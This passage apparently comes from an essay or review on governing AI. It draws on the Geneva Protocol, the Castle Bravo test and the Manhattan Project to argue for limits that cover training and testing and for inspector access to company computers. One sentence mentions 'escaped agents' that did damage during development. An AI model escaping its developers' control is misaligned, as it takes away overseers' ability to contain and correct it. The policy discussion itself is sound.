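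Harper draws a more hopeful lesson from the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The precedent is only partly useful, because the Protocol banned using chemical weapons in war but let countries keep making them. An AI system might do its damage during development, before anyone decides to use it, as the escaped agents did. Limits on AI would therefore have to cover training and testing, and inspectors would need access to the companies' computers.

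The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb understood it better than AI developers understand their models, yet the explosion was far larger than they had predicted. This is a warning about thresholds, because a company that has to prove its safeguards before each step needs to know roughly how big the step will be.

The atomic scientists also learned that work begun as a race can continue after the rival is defeated. Many of them had joined the project to beat Germany to the bomb, but the project continued after Germany surrendered, about ten weeks before the Trinity test.
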